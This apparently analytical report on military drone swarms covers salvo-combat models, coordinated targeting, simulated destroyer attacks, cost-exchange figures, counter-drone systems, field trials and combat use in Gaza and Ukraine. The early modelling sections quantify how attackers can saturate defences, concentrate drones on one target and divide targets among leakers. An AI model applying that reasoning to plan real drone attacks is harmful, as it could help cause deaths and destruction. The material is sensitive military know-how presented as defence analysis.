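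These figures assume that the defence stops every accurate shot until it is saturated and none after that. In another simple model, the defence can engage every drone but hits only 80% of them, so it lets through 2 out of 10, 4 out of 20 and 8 out of 40. The number that get through then grows only in proportion to the size of the attack. Real defences combine the two patterns, missing some drones while they still have ammunition and stopping some once they are becoming overloaded.

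The drones must also arrive together. If the 40 drones come in four waves of ten and the defenders can reload between waves, none gets through. A planner can arrange this timing before launch, so it does not require a swarm.

Hughes assumed that the attacker spreads its shots evenly across the targets, but warned that this can be a mistake. Suppose each of four ships can stop three drones, but can protect only itself. If the attacker sends three drones at each ship, none of the 12 get through, but if it sends all 12 at one ship, nine do.

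Hughes tried many combinations of values and found that having more ships was the most consistent advantage. If force A has twice as many ships as force B, B can match A only if each of its ships has twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power of an A ship.

Thomas Beall, one of Hughes's students, checked simple combat equations against 14 sea battles of the two world wars. The equations reproduced the results well when Beall put in what had happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Hughes concluded that without this information, no model, however complex, could have predicted the battles.

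Another student, Jeffrey Cares, put the model into words as laws of salvo warfare. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) records one law, that damage depends on the attacker's pulse minus the defender's actions. Cares also compared the equations with 275 battles in a naval war game, in which ships exchanged 1,900 missiles. One main reason the results differed was that several ships fired at the same target, a failure of coordination. Armstrong, of Brock University in Canada, later compared a version that includes chance with detailed simulations of 486 scenarios. It matched them very well unless the missiles tended to succeed or fail together. Drones that run the same software and rely on the same radio links could easily fail together.

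### What coordination adds

Suppose the defence that can stop 12 drones protects ten targets of equal value, such as parked aircraft. If 22 drones arrive, ten get through. If each of these picks a target at random, without knowing what the others have picked, the chance that it does not pick a particular aircraft is 9 in 10. The chance that none of the ten picks that aircraft is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, the drones hit about 6.5 aircraft and waste the other 3.5 strikes on aircraft that another drone has also picked. If they divide the targets among themselves, for example by the auction described earlier, they hit all ten.

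A competent planner, however, would assign each unlinked drone a target before launch, with two or three drones to each aircraft, which recovers part of the difference. The table gives the average number of aircraft hit if the defence shoots down 12 drones at random.

| Drones arriving | Leakers | Hit if drones choose at random | Hit if a planner assigns targets before launch | Hit if leakers divide the targets |
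|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 22 | 10 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 30 | 18 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 28 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10 |

As with the parked trucks in the earlier example, coordination helps most when the number of drones that get through is close to the number of targets. In the table, 30 unlinked drones with assigned targets do almost as well as 22 that coordinate, so an attacker should prefer the swarm only if the radios and software add less than about a third to the cost of each drone.

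The calculation assumes that every leaker destroys its target, that no drone damages two aircraft at once, and that each leaker always knows which targets the others have taken. If only half of the strikes succeed, ten leakers destroy an average of five aircraft when they divide the targets and four when they choose at random, so the gain from dividing targets falls from 3.5 aircraft to one. If every strike succeeds but jamming splits the ten leakers into two groups of five that cannot communicate with each other, they hit 7.5 aircraft on average. Dividing targets gives no advantage against a single large target, such as one ship.

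It also leaves out ways coordination might produce more leakers. Linked drones might detect that one side of the defence is weak and shift towards it, or some might jam a radar while others attack. The number 12 would then be lower for a swarm than for a salvo, but the equations cannot show by how much.

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, directly compared cooperating and independent vehicles, though in a search rather than an attack. They simulated 4 to 20 underwater vehicles that divide up an area, scan it and carry the data home, while some are lost at random. In one version, the vehicles pass data to a neighbour whenever they meet at the edge of their sectors, and the survivors cover for lost vehicles. In the other, each vehicle works alone, and a lost vehicle's data is lost with it.

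Over millions of runs, vehicles that shared data covered clearly more than those that did not. Coverage rose with the number of vehicles along a differently shaped curve in each case, so no fixed multiple of extra vehicles would close the gap. Clark and colleagues assumed, however, that news of a loss reaches the whole group at once, whereas in practice it would spread from neighbour to neighbour.

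### Simulated attacks

The best-known kind of simulation models a drone attack on a warship. *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a study by eight students at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulates eight drones attacking an American destroyer at once as it heads into port. Four are radio-controlled aircraft carrying explosives, and the other four are Harpies, Israeli drones that home in on radar signals. All fly at about 250 kilometres per hour.

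The students ruled out the ship's missiles and its main gun because the drones would be too close by the time the crew detected them, and because civilians were nearby. That left two Phalanx guns and six smaller ones. At 1,000 metres the crew had a 40% chance of detecting each drone, and the chance rose as it came closer. Each burst had a 10% to 30% chance of destroying its target, and a drone that survived the guns had a 90% chance of hitting the ship.

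In 500 runs with eight drones, an average of 3.82 hit the destroyer. With ten drones the average rose to 5.4, so about 1.6 of the two additional drones hit. This is close to the salvo equation's result for a saturated defence, in which every further shot gets through. The students used unclassified placeholders for the probabilities, so the figures are weak evidence about a real destroyer in 2012 and weaker evidence about one today. Despite the title, the model describes a salvo, in which drones, each with a speed and a chance of hitting, arrive together without communicating.

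Clark and colleagues simulated something closer to a battle between swarms. A red group flies towards a valuable target, and a blue group takes off to stop it. The drones on each side stay together using rules like those of Reynolds's boids, and every drone shoots at the nearest enemy. Red drones swerve around blue ones, while blue drones head for the centre of the red group. With 40 drones and identical weapons on each side, red destroyed all the blue drones and then the target. Red won because its avoidance rule made its drones spread out and fly around the defenders, who ended up chasing them from behind.

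They then varied the size of the two groups, from 50 to 100 attackers and 30 to 400 defenders, along with the range and rate of fire of the weapons. The number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers. It rose much more slowly with the attackers' rate of fire, roughly as the ratio of that rate to the defenders' rate, raised to the power of 0.6. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire therefore reduces the number needed by only about a third. Lanchester's law, a century-old formula, gives the same relation with a power of 0.5, which is close to what the simulation found by tracking every drone.

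The range of the defenders' weapons had a less predictable effect. Below a certain range, the attack became as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger. Clark and colleagues suggest how a planner might use their formula to choose between two defensive drones, one that fires twice as fast and one that has 50% more range. Under the formula, defending against 50 attackers takes about 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the long-range ones. They stress that these relations are properties of the model, which nobody has yet checked against real hardware.

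A single modelling choice can greatly change the estimate of how many defenders are needed to stop a swarm. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three ways of calculating the number needed against a swarm of 50, which give 21, 52 and 65. The lowest figure comes from a model in which drones that have probably been shot down still influence how the others fly. A planner who relied on that model would buy fewer than half the defenders that the other two require.

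### What each side pays

The cost-exchange argument compares what the attacker spends on a drone with what the defender spends to stop it. Dnes.bg's *Нова система с изкуствен интелект сваля дронове Shahed за секунди*, a Bulgarian news report from June 2026, says that most estimates put the price of a Shahed at roughly $40,000 to $80,000, and that Ukraine could not afford to keep stopping them with expensive surface-to-air missiles.

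Interceptor prices vary far more than drone prices. If the defence fires two missiles at each drone, it spends less than the attacker only if a missile costs less than half as much as a drone, which puts the limit at $20,000 to $40,000. If a missile costs $300,000, a round figure for illustration, and a drone costs $60,000, the defence spends five times as much as the attacker when it fires one missile per drone and ten times as much when it fires two.

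Saturation also lowers the attacker's cost per hit. Against the defence that stops 12 drones, each hit costs the attacker $100,000 to $200,000 in an attack by 20 drones and $57,000 to $114,000 in an attack by 40. An attack by 10 drones costs $400,000 to $800,000 and hits nothing, although it may use up interceptors.

A defender fires to protect whatever the drone is about to hit, so the interceptor's cost should be compared with the damage it prevents rather than with the price of the drone. A $300,000 interceptor that works 80% of the time is worth firing whenever the drone would otherwise do more than $375,000 of damage. The damage from a hit on a warship, a power station or an occupied block of flats would easily exceed that.

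In the 2012 destroyer study, extra Phalanx guns for all 62 destroyers would have cost $816 million over 12 years, or about $13 million per ship, and would have reduced the average number of hits from 3.82 to 2.50. The cost per ship is many times the price of eight small drones, but very little compared with the price of a destroyer, which is more than a billion dollars.

The price ratio between missiles and drones matters in a long war, when both sides have to keep buying them. Each missile fired leaves fewer for later attacks, so a defender who makes the right choice at every shot can still run out and have to choose which targets to leave undefended. An attacker can make this happen sooner with decoys, which need only look enough like a real drone to draw a shot.

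### How a defender can reply

The number 12 in the example can change, and defenders are working to raise it. Their methods differ in what they use up for each attacker.

A defence that relies on guided missiles uses up at least one for each drone it shoots down. In June 2026 the American arms company Lockheed Martin announced that a missile from its GRIZZLY launcher had destroyed a one-way attack drone at a proving ground in Arizona. The company built and tested the system in under 45 days. *Lockheed's GRIZZLY C-UAS system downs attack drone in live-fire demo* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the launcher holds up to eight missiles in a 10-foot shipping container. Stopping forty drones would therefore take five full containers, even if every missile hit. The test showed that the radar, software and missile work together against one drone, but not that they can stop forty.

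Gun ammunition is cheap, but time limits how many drones a gun can stop, because it fires at one, checks the result and then turns to the next. In the destroyer study, an incoming drone was within reach of the Phalanx guns for only about seven seconds. Better aim helps by shortening the time spent on each target. Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones*, reports a successful test of software that lets guns on a moving vehicle hit a moving drone. Time also limits lasers, because the beam must stay on one drone long enough to damage it. Lockheed Martin's *C-UAS Challenge* describes a 2025 demonstration in which a radar directed a laser to track one small drone. The laser fired in a separate test, at a stationary target more than 700 metres away.

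One jamming transmitter can affect every drone within its reach that depends on the signal it blocks. In the destroyer study, adding jammers to the extra guns reduced the average number of hits from 2.50 to 1.56, but the jammers stopped only the four radio-controlled drones. Adding decoys against the radar-seeking Harpies brought the average down to 1.12. The jammers and decoys together cost more than $2 billion, compared with $816 million for the guns.

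Jamming can help against a swarm even if it brings down no drones. If it cuts the links between the ten leakers in the earlier example and they choose targets at random, they hit 6.5 aircraft on average instead of ten. Jamming has no effect on a salvo of drones that store their targets in memory and navigate without satellites.

High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics even if it is not receiving radio signals. A burst reaches every drone in the beam, so it destroys more drones when more are present. Lanchester's successors call this unaimed fire, and it removes the advantage that the square law gives a larger attacking force. Simkins (2026), in *Lockheed Martin's Morfius X-Rotor built to fry 50 enemy drones*, reports the company's claim that this recoverable system can destroy 50 drones in one flight. The company is bringing the system to market, and no published test confirms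 the figure. Attackers could shield the electronics or fly the drones further apart, but flying further apart would weaken the radio links that hold a swarm together. Microwaves may therefore be more of a threat to a swarm than to a salvo.

Interceptor drones that ram their targets can be used only once, but they can be much cheaper than missiles. One that succeeds half the time breaks even against a $40,000 Shahed if it costs $20,000. Interceptors attacking in a group, like the attackers themselves, can duplicate effort by choosing the same targets. If ten interceptors each choose at random among ten attackers, they engage only about 6.5 of them on average.

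*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) simulates defenders that each chase the nearest attacker and defenders that take account of which attackers the others are covering. In the median run against attackers that dodge, 17% of attackers reached the target when each defender chased the nearest one, and none did when the defenders took account of each other. In the worst run, the figures were 80% and 25%. More elaborate tactics from game theory did no better than this simple coordination in either the median or the worst run. The model treats the moment of interception very crudely, and according to the paper, its results would be meaningless at very high closing speeds.

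Shared tactics can even make up for slower drones. In *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games*, also from 2026, nine defenders flying at up to 4 metres per second caught all eight attackers, which flew at 5, by getting into position first. A Shahed flies roughly ten times as fast as these drones. An earlier thesis, *Defensive swarm* (Padgett, 2017), found that a simulated swarm could deter 95% of attackers if each drone had no more than 0.18 square miles to cover and at least 40% of the drones were armed. By those figures, defending ten square miles would take 56 drones, 23 of them armed.

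Lockheed has begun testing a defensive swarm outdoors. It showed the system, called Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept (CARI), at T-REX, a US Army event for trying out prototypes. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), a radar detects the incoming drones, and software works out where to block them and orders a truck-mounted launcher to release the defenders. They fly as a flock to form a three-dimensional "wall" in the attackers' path. The wall changes shape when the attackers split up or accelerate, and it held when two of its drones temporarily lost their connection. One operator managed the whole group. The launch is automatic, but the defenders lock onto individual attackers only after the operator switches them to a final guidance mode.

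Antipov (2026), in *Lockheed показала автономную ПВО из самоорганизующихся дронов*, a Russian trade report, notes that Lockheed did not disclose how many drones took part, how the defenders destroy their targets, or how many they destroyed. Lockheed describes the final lock-on as "establishing the ability for active intercepts", which is not a report of an interception. The demonstration is good evidence that a group of drones can rearrange itself in front of a moving threat, but it does not provide a value for b₃, the number of attackers each defender can stop. Without that value, nobody can calculate how large an attack the wall would survive.

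## Field trials and military programmes

Lockheed Martin did not disclose how many drones its flying wall stopped, and most public accounts of swarm trials omit similar figures. Armed forces and companies readily announce how many vehicles took part and what they did, but rarely how many crashed, lost contact or missed. The most detailed account of failures comes from the engineers who built the swarm for an American programme that ended in 2021.

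### Perdix and OFFSET

The Perdix drop of October 2016 took place at China Lake, a US Navy weapons range in California. The 103 drones had to form up after leaving the fighters and then fly as a group. According to a Defense Department list reported by the trade publication GovConWire, they demonstrated collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", which usually means that the group closes up when it loses a member. The flocking and consensus methods described earlier can produce all three. But the list contains no measurements, such as how many drones survived the release or how quickly the group closed a gap. The drop is good evidence only that a hundred small drones can fly together over a test range.

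DARPA ran a longer series of trials, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), from 2018 to 2021. It aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of flying and driving robots in cities. The trials began indoors at a New York Fire Department training site and ended in November 2021 with the field experiment FX-6, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each brought a swarm.

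Northrop Grumman's part is better documented. The mock town was about 300 metres across and had some forty-five buildings. In the trial's scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion there, and the swarm had to find and secure the people responsible. Printed square codes, similar to QR codes, represented fighters, medics, bombs and harmless objects. A robot could spot the outer part of a code from a distance but had to come closer to read the inner part, which showed whether the object was hostile. Small computers with Bluetooth transmitters simulated the weapons, so a mock bomb could disable a robot that came too near. Taranta and colleagues count 1,901 codes, 136 of these computers and more than eight kilometres of network cable.

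The company brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 wheeled rovers and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. By the end of the two weeks, a single operator with a laptop and a mouse was giving orders to 174 of them at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. To start one run, the operator drew 14 areas, routes and other marks on a map and attached nine ready-made tactics to them, but did not steer the vehicles. The fixed-wing aircraft scanned the whole town first, the quadcopters followed a minute later to search three districts, and a minute after that the rovers set off along the routes. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found about 600 of the codes in the first 20 minutes.

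The mission had four phases (scouting, isolating the targets, raiding the buildings and seizing ground). Northrop Grumman mainly took part in the first, because the rovers could not determine their positions accurately enough to drive through a doorway. When one vehicle failed at a task, another had to take over or the commander had to change the plan. Vehicles sometimes sat idle because the operator had no useful order to give. Others hit obstacles, and the crew repaired them on site. Even vehicles of the same model behaved differently, which complicated the programming.

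The trial also exposed a weakness in the software. The mesh network had no central point, but the program that turned the operator's orders into tasks ran in one place. The operator could not command a vehicle if the program failed or lost contact with it. Taranta and colleagues planned to run the program on the robots themselves. A small company, Heron Systems, had demonstrated a partial remedy at an earlier OFFSET trial in Georgia, using a decentralised auction that let vehicles out of the operator's reach take on tasks through their neighbours.

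Northrop Grumman presents the 174 vehicles as proof that one person can control more than 150. One person entered all the orders, but a separate commander decided what they should be, so two people shared the job of the swarm commander. An engineer watched the vehicles' condition, an officer ran operations on the ground, eight or nine others handled logistics, deployment and safety, and a specialist from the radio supplier looked after the network. Counting everyone, there were 12 or 13 vehicles per person. The people in the main roles were also experts in the system, and all but one had taken part in earlier trials. In battle, an army unit would not need safety spotters in the streets, but it would also lack the help of the designers, who were on the roof during the trial. Other researchers used OFFSET to measure the workload of the people in charge, which the vehicle count does not capture.

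DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) is much more positive. It reports more than 300 vehicles from the two companies, along with simulated ones that joined the mission, and mentions no failures. Timothy Chung, the programme manager, said that swarm capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". The release also advertises a "drone carrier" that can launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones. Taranta and colleagues, who flew drones from this system, explain that it has only two launch pads on its roof, so it clogs when many drones have to leave at once and works better for keeping a few in the air for a long time.

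### Trials in 2026

Five years later, the British Army is experimenting with a swarm of eight aircraft. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, tested two designs, one from BlueBear, owned by Sweden's Saab, and one from a group led by Applied Intuition. By September 2026 the army had completed eight weeks of experiments, and more are planned through 2027. The drones' main job is reconnaissance for forward troops. An operator commands them as a group, but Dstl does not explain how much they decide for themselves. It reports no failures.

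The British trial uses only eight drones, compared with 174 in FX-6, but soldiers from the army's trials unit are flying them. The army can therefore learn whether people who did not design a swarm can use it, which FX-6 could not show. It will learn less about what happens when the swarm grows. Eight vehicles form 28 possible pairs and 174 form 15,051, and radio traffic can grow with the number of pairs. At its fourth OFFSET trial, Northrop Grumman was still learning how badly its first network coped with large numbers of vehicles.

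Britain also took part in a three-week trial with Australia and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS security pact, near Copehill Down, a mock village on Salisbury Plain. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) gives no number of drones. The three countries spent the first two weeks preparing and planning, and took turns flying missions in the third. Whatever a British swarm found went to a British server, which immediately passed it on to American and Australian servers. This let each country see what the others' drones had seen. The army's description does not mention drones of one country changing their task in response to another's, so the three swarms do not appear to have operated as one. The arrangement also makes the servers an obvious target.

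The three armies had to agree in advance on what a swarm may and may not do. They also pooled images to train their recognition software, work that an Irish Guards drone pilot called "a mammoth task". Next year's trial will mix real drones with simulated ones to reach the size of swarm an army might use in combat, as OFFSET did in 2021.

China showed its Atlas system on state television on 25 March 2026. A launch vehicle, the Swarm-2, releases the drones, and a command vehicle and a support vehicle accompany it. State television called this the first demonstration of the whole process, but Global Times does not report the number of drones or any results, such as hits on a target. CETC's research institute, in an article that Global Times summarised, considers swarms of identical drones mature but still sees problems in keeping mixed groups of vehicles working under jamming, spotting small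 targets against a cluttered background, and coordinating vehicles in the air, on land and at sea.

The institute also complained that Chinese companies were duplicating one another's projects, using incompatible interfaces and chasing publicity. It warned that "hundreds of drones flying together" easily impress people, but that this does not show they are useful in combat. It called for more frequent and more realistic tests. These criticisms would apply equally in other countries.

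The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. Several flew together in the United States on 26 October 2026. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that this was the first time they had done so, and that they used software from the company Shield AI and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* adds that Shield AI did not disclose how many drones flew or which models. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that in a separate test the software carried out directives from the pilot of an F-22 fighter.

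Shield AI called the tactics "collaborative", which suggests that the drones divided the work among themselves, but drones can fly in formation without doing that. The flight matters more because it is part of a large programme, for which the Air Force has requested $2.37 billion in fiscal year 2027. The Air Force wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

### Swarm Forge and the orchestration challenge

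The American military has held many swarm demonstrations but has few swarms in its units. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) describes a solicitation in which the Pentagon's AI office admitted that the country "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots. Swarm Forge is the Pentagon's main attempt to fix this. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, made it one of seven urgent AI projects and described it as a competition to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. Each project had six months to show its future users a first result.

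Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the memo, told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (an AI system doing something its users did not intend). He also ordered officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law.

The first Swarm Forge demonstration had taken place the day before, at Camp Blanding in Florida. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), troops launched four FPV drones at a column of inflatable tanks. A lead drone guided the other three, and the tanks blew up almost simultaneously. An official said that a single operator had commanded three types of drone over a shared communications system, but did not answer when asked whether the drones had used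 AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports the account of Auterion, which supplied the software, that three drones hit three targets on 13 January. The two accounts agree on the number of drones if the leader carried no explosives, but they give different dates.

Neither account describes what the other drones would have done if one had crashed on the way. If they would have reassigned its target among themselves, the group was a swarm in the sense used here. If each would have continued to its own tank, the trial showed that one person can launch and time several strikes, which is useful but does not require a swarm.

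Auterion's next public demonstration, on a farm in Maryland, was easier to classify. RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report from August 2026, describes five quadcopters that rose in a V formation. An operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone a section to hit. The drones then steered themselves into the tank's side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. Because the operator had already divided up the tank, the drones needed autonomy to stay on target but little coordination.

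Further rounds of Swarm Forge, called Crucibles, have more demanding requirements. A swarm of at least four drones must carry out a whole mission, such as finding a target, tracking it and striking it. Control has to be decentralised so that losing one drone does not stop the others, and the swarm must cope with jamming and the loss of satellite navigation. It should also combine drones and software from different companies. The Pentagon's office wants both "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm and "meaningful human command" over it, but does not explain how much intervention is enough to keep command meaningful. The swarm's recognition software should also be able to change, during a mission, what kinds of target it recognises and how confident it must be before it labels something a target. A commander who approved the settings before launch might not know which settings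 are in use an hour later.

Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the CDAO received 133 submissions for the round of 22 to 26 June and chose 25 companies, including Anduril, Auterion, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Shield AI. Some of the companies attended only as observers. Winning entries are supposed to reach operational units within 90 days as complete packages of drones, software and tactics.

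Swarm Forge is a competition for working swarms, and a second competition is for the orchestration software that coordinates them. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, opened this second challenge, worth up to $100 million, and gave companies 12 days to enter. Its partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation that works on autonomous forces. They want software that turns a commander's orders, given by voice, text or touch, into tasks for a mixed fleet of vehicles from different makers. The companies go through increasingly difficult rounds, and any that fails one is eliminated.

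Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the group, said in the announcement from DIU (2026) that commanders should be able to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without clicking through menus. He also wanted the human always to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This is hard to achieve, especially for swarms that use learned or purely local methods and may have no plan to show. In November ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* described the competition as still under way, with live tests of how well each entry reduces the operator's workload and connects different kinds of vehicle. One goal is for a single operator to control vehicles in more than one domain, such as air and sea. Testing workload does not show whether operators understand the system, because an operator with a light workload can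 still be wrong about what it is doing.

### A command for autonomous warfare

By the summer of 2026 several offices were running unmanned programmes, and Hegseth began to consolidate them. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo of 29 June, created a single manager for most small and medium-sized drones, unmanned boats and ground vehicles, defences against drones, and swarming software. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group now answers to this manager, who controls its budget lines and missions, though its staff stay where they were. The manager has no authority over how forces use the weapons in operations.

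The same manager decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees its operational testing, sets its safety standards and can stop it from reaching units. Combining these powers shortens the path from trial to purchase, but it also means that an office whose purpose is to field drones quickly helps judge whether they are ready.

Hegseth went further on 30 September and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money and equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who directed the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL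 senior chief. The team's first job is to prototype a way of buying weapons in which the troops who use a system work directly with the companies that make it.

West and Strasiser set out the timetable in a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The military services were to receive instructions on new careers in robotics by 4 December, and Pentagon officials are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the month. The president should have a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability, its first usable form, by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange".

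For now the command exists on paper. According to National Law Review, the president can create it without a new law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate has to confirm its commander. Its special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The Senate Armed Services Committee has its own version of the command in the annual defence bill, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, but less power over purchasing. Meanwhile, on 1 October the Army's acting secretary ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and told the service to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

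None of these documents requires a swarm. A command could meet its goals by buying hundreds of thousands of drones that do not communicate with each other, and much of the American effort is taking this approach. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reports that by mid-September the Army had issued 10,000 small one-way attack drones and was issuing another 30,000, enough for every squad, though it still had to train the pilots.

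### Limits of demonstrations

The organisers of a demonstration choose the conditions. At FX-6 the team had an hour to prepare for each run and a digital map of the town's buildings, kerbs, walls and power lines. The map left out the trees, so the operator marked them by hand. The commander started the mission once enough of the vehicles had switched on properly. An attacker in a war can sometimes choose the moment too, but will not have such a detailed map, and the defenders will have moved things since the area was surveyed.

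Trials also usually take place in good radio conditions. Before each run at FX-6, the crew checked the links and fixed any network problems. Jamming is hard to arrange at home because it can affect civilian aircraft and telephones. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's drone programme, told reporters in September that working groups with the Federal Aviation Administration and others were looking for ways to give soldiers realistic training at their own bases. Trials with clear radio channels show a swarm at its greatest advantage over a salvo.

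Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania described in Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026), came closest to a contested trial. Nearly 1,000 personnel fought mock battles against each other in changeable weather, with jammers and anti-drone weapons on the field, and collected data on more than 20 systems using common standards. Soldiers sometimes massed "tens of drones at a time" to pin the other side down. The article does not explain whether the drones coordinated with one another, so each may have had its own pilot.

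Targets in demonstrations tend to be easier to find and recognise than targets in war. The tank in Maryland stood still in a field while an operator pointed at it. The codes at Fort Campbell were designed for cameras to read, so FX-6 tested coordination and navigation but hardly tested recognition. The inflatable tanks in Florida were a stranger choice, because armies use them as decoys and a drone that dived into one in battle would have been fooled.

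Repeating a mission with the links between the vehicles switched off would help separate the effect of coordination from the effect of numbers. None of the published accounts of these trials includes that comparison. The four drones at Camp Blanding might have done as well if each had been given only a target and a timer.

Unpublished failures distort the picture even if every announcement is true. If a manoeuvre works half the time and a company tries it three times, the chance of at least one success is 87.5%. If the company then releases only a video of a success, viewers cannot tell the manoeuvre from one that always works. The orchestration challenge may give a more complete picture, because the Pentagon plans to publish the results once the competition ends. The most useful part would be what went wrong for the eliminated companies.

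## What has been seen in combat

Combat tests drones more harshly than demonstrations do, but it is less well documented. Most of the information comes from armies that are still fighting, companies that sell the software, and people on the ground, who can count drones but cannot see whether the drones are exchanging messages.

### Gaza, May 2021

Several writers credit Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, during its eleven-day conflict with Hamas in May 2021. Much of the public account comes from one officer, a company commander in the Paratroopers Brigade whom the army identifies only as Major "Mem". The major told the Israeli news site Walla that the company had flown more than 30 sorties with "drone swarms", which collected intelligence and helped other drones attack. The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) adds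 that small groups of quadcopters flew over southern Gaza, each drone watching its own patch of ground. When a rocket or mortar was launched, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the launch site.

According to Defense Update, a trade publication, the unit had been a mortar company until the army rebuilt it to find and destroy hidden targets, with drones from the Israeli firm Elbit Systems. The drones' pictures went into the army's command software, which combined them with intercepted communications and other intelligence. Soldiers at the company's command post then assessed the targets and chose which to strike. Defense Update reports that dozens of targets were destroyed, each within minutes. Much of that speed probably came from letting the company commander approve attacks that would otherwise have gone up through several headquarters, which can take hours.

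The accounts do not establish how coordinated the Israeli drones were. They were a swarm if the remaining drones spread out to cover the area of one that was lost, but were acting like a well-planned salvo if each kept to an area a planner had assigned it before take-off. The Times of Israel reported that the drones communicated with each other, but not what they communicated. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, calls them the first combat swarm and adds that how they communicated is unclear.

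Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in unconventional weapons, called Israel's drones over Gaza a "true drone swarm" in Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021). But his evidence was only that a few drones seemed to have coordinated their searches, and there was no indication that they had selected whom to kill. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar told The Times of Israel about a basic kind of swarm in which an operator steers one drone and four others copy it. Such a group would barely meet this report's definition of a swarm.

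A later, AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), describes the drones as "fully autonomous" and attributes numerous deaths to them, with no human intervention after launch. This contradicts Defense Update's description of soldiers choosing targets at a command post.

### Russia's Shahed raids

Russia's raids on Ukraine have produced far more data, but on weapons at the bottom of the ladder. Russia mixes cheap decoys, such as the Gerbera, with the Shaheds and varies their routes and altitudes. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), the Ukrainian commentator Artem Veselov writes that there is no public evidence of hundreds of Shaheds sharing out targets, replacing lost drones or regrouping in flight. The raids are therefore the best available evidence of what large numbers of drones achieve without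 coordination.

| Month | Launched, 2025 | Stopped, 2025 | Launched, 2026 | Stopped, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 97% | – | – |
| February | 3,904 | 97% | – | – |
| March | 4,198 | 91% | 6,462 | 90% |
| April | 2,422 | 84% | 6,583 | 89% |
| May | 4,003 | 82% | 7,503 | 92% |
| June | 5,438 | 86% | 5,744 | 90% |
| July | 6,297 | 89% | 4,861 | 87% |
| August | 4,128 | 84% | – | – |
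| September | 5,643 | 87% | – | – |
| October | 5,298 | 81% | 6,473 | 75% |
| November | 5,447 | 85% | 6,421 | 82% |
| December | 5,131 | 83% | – | – |

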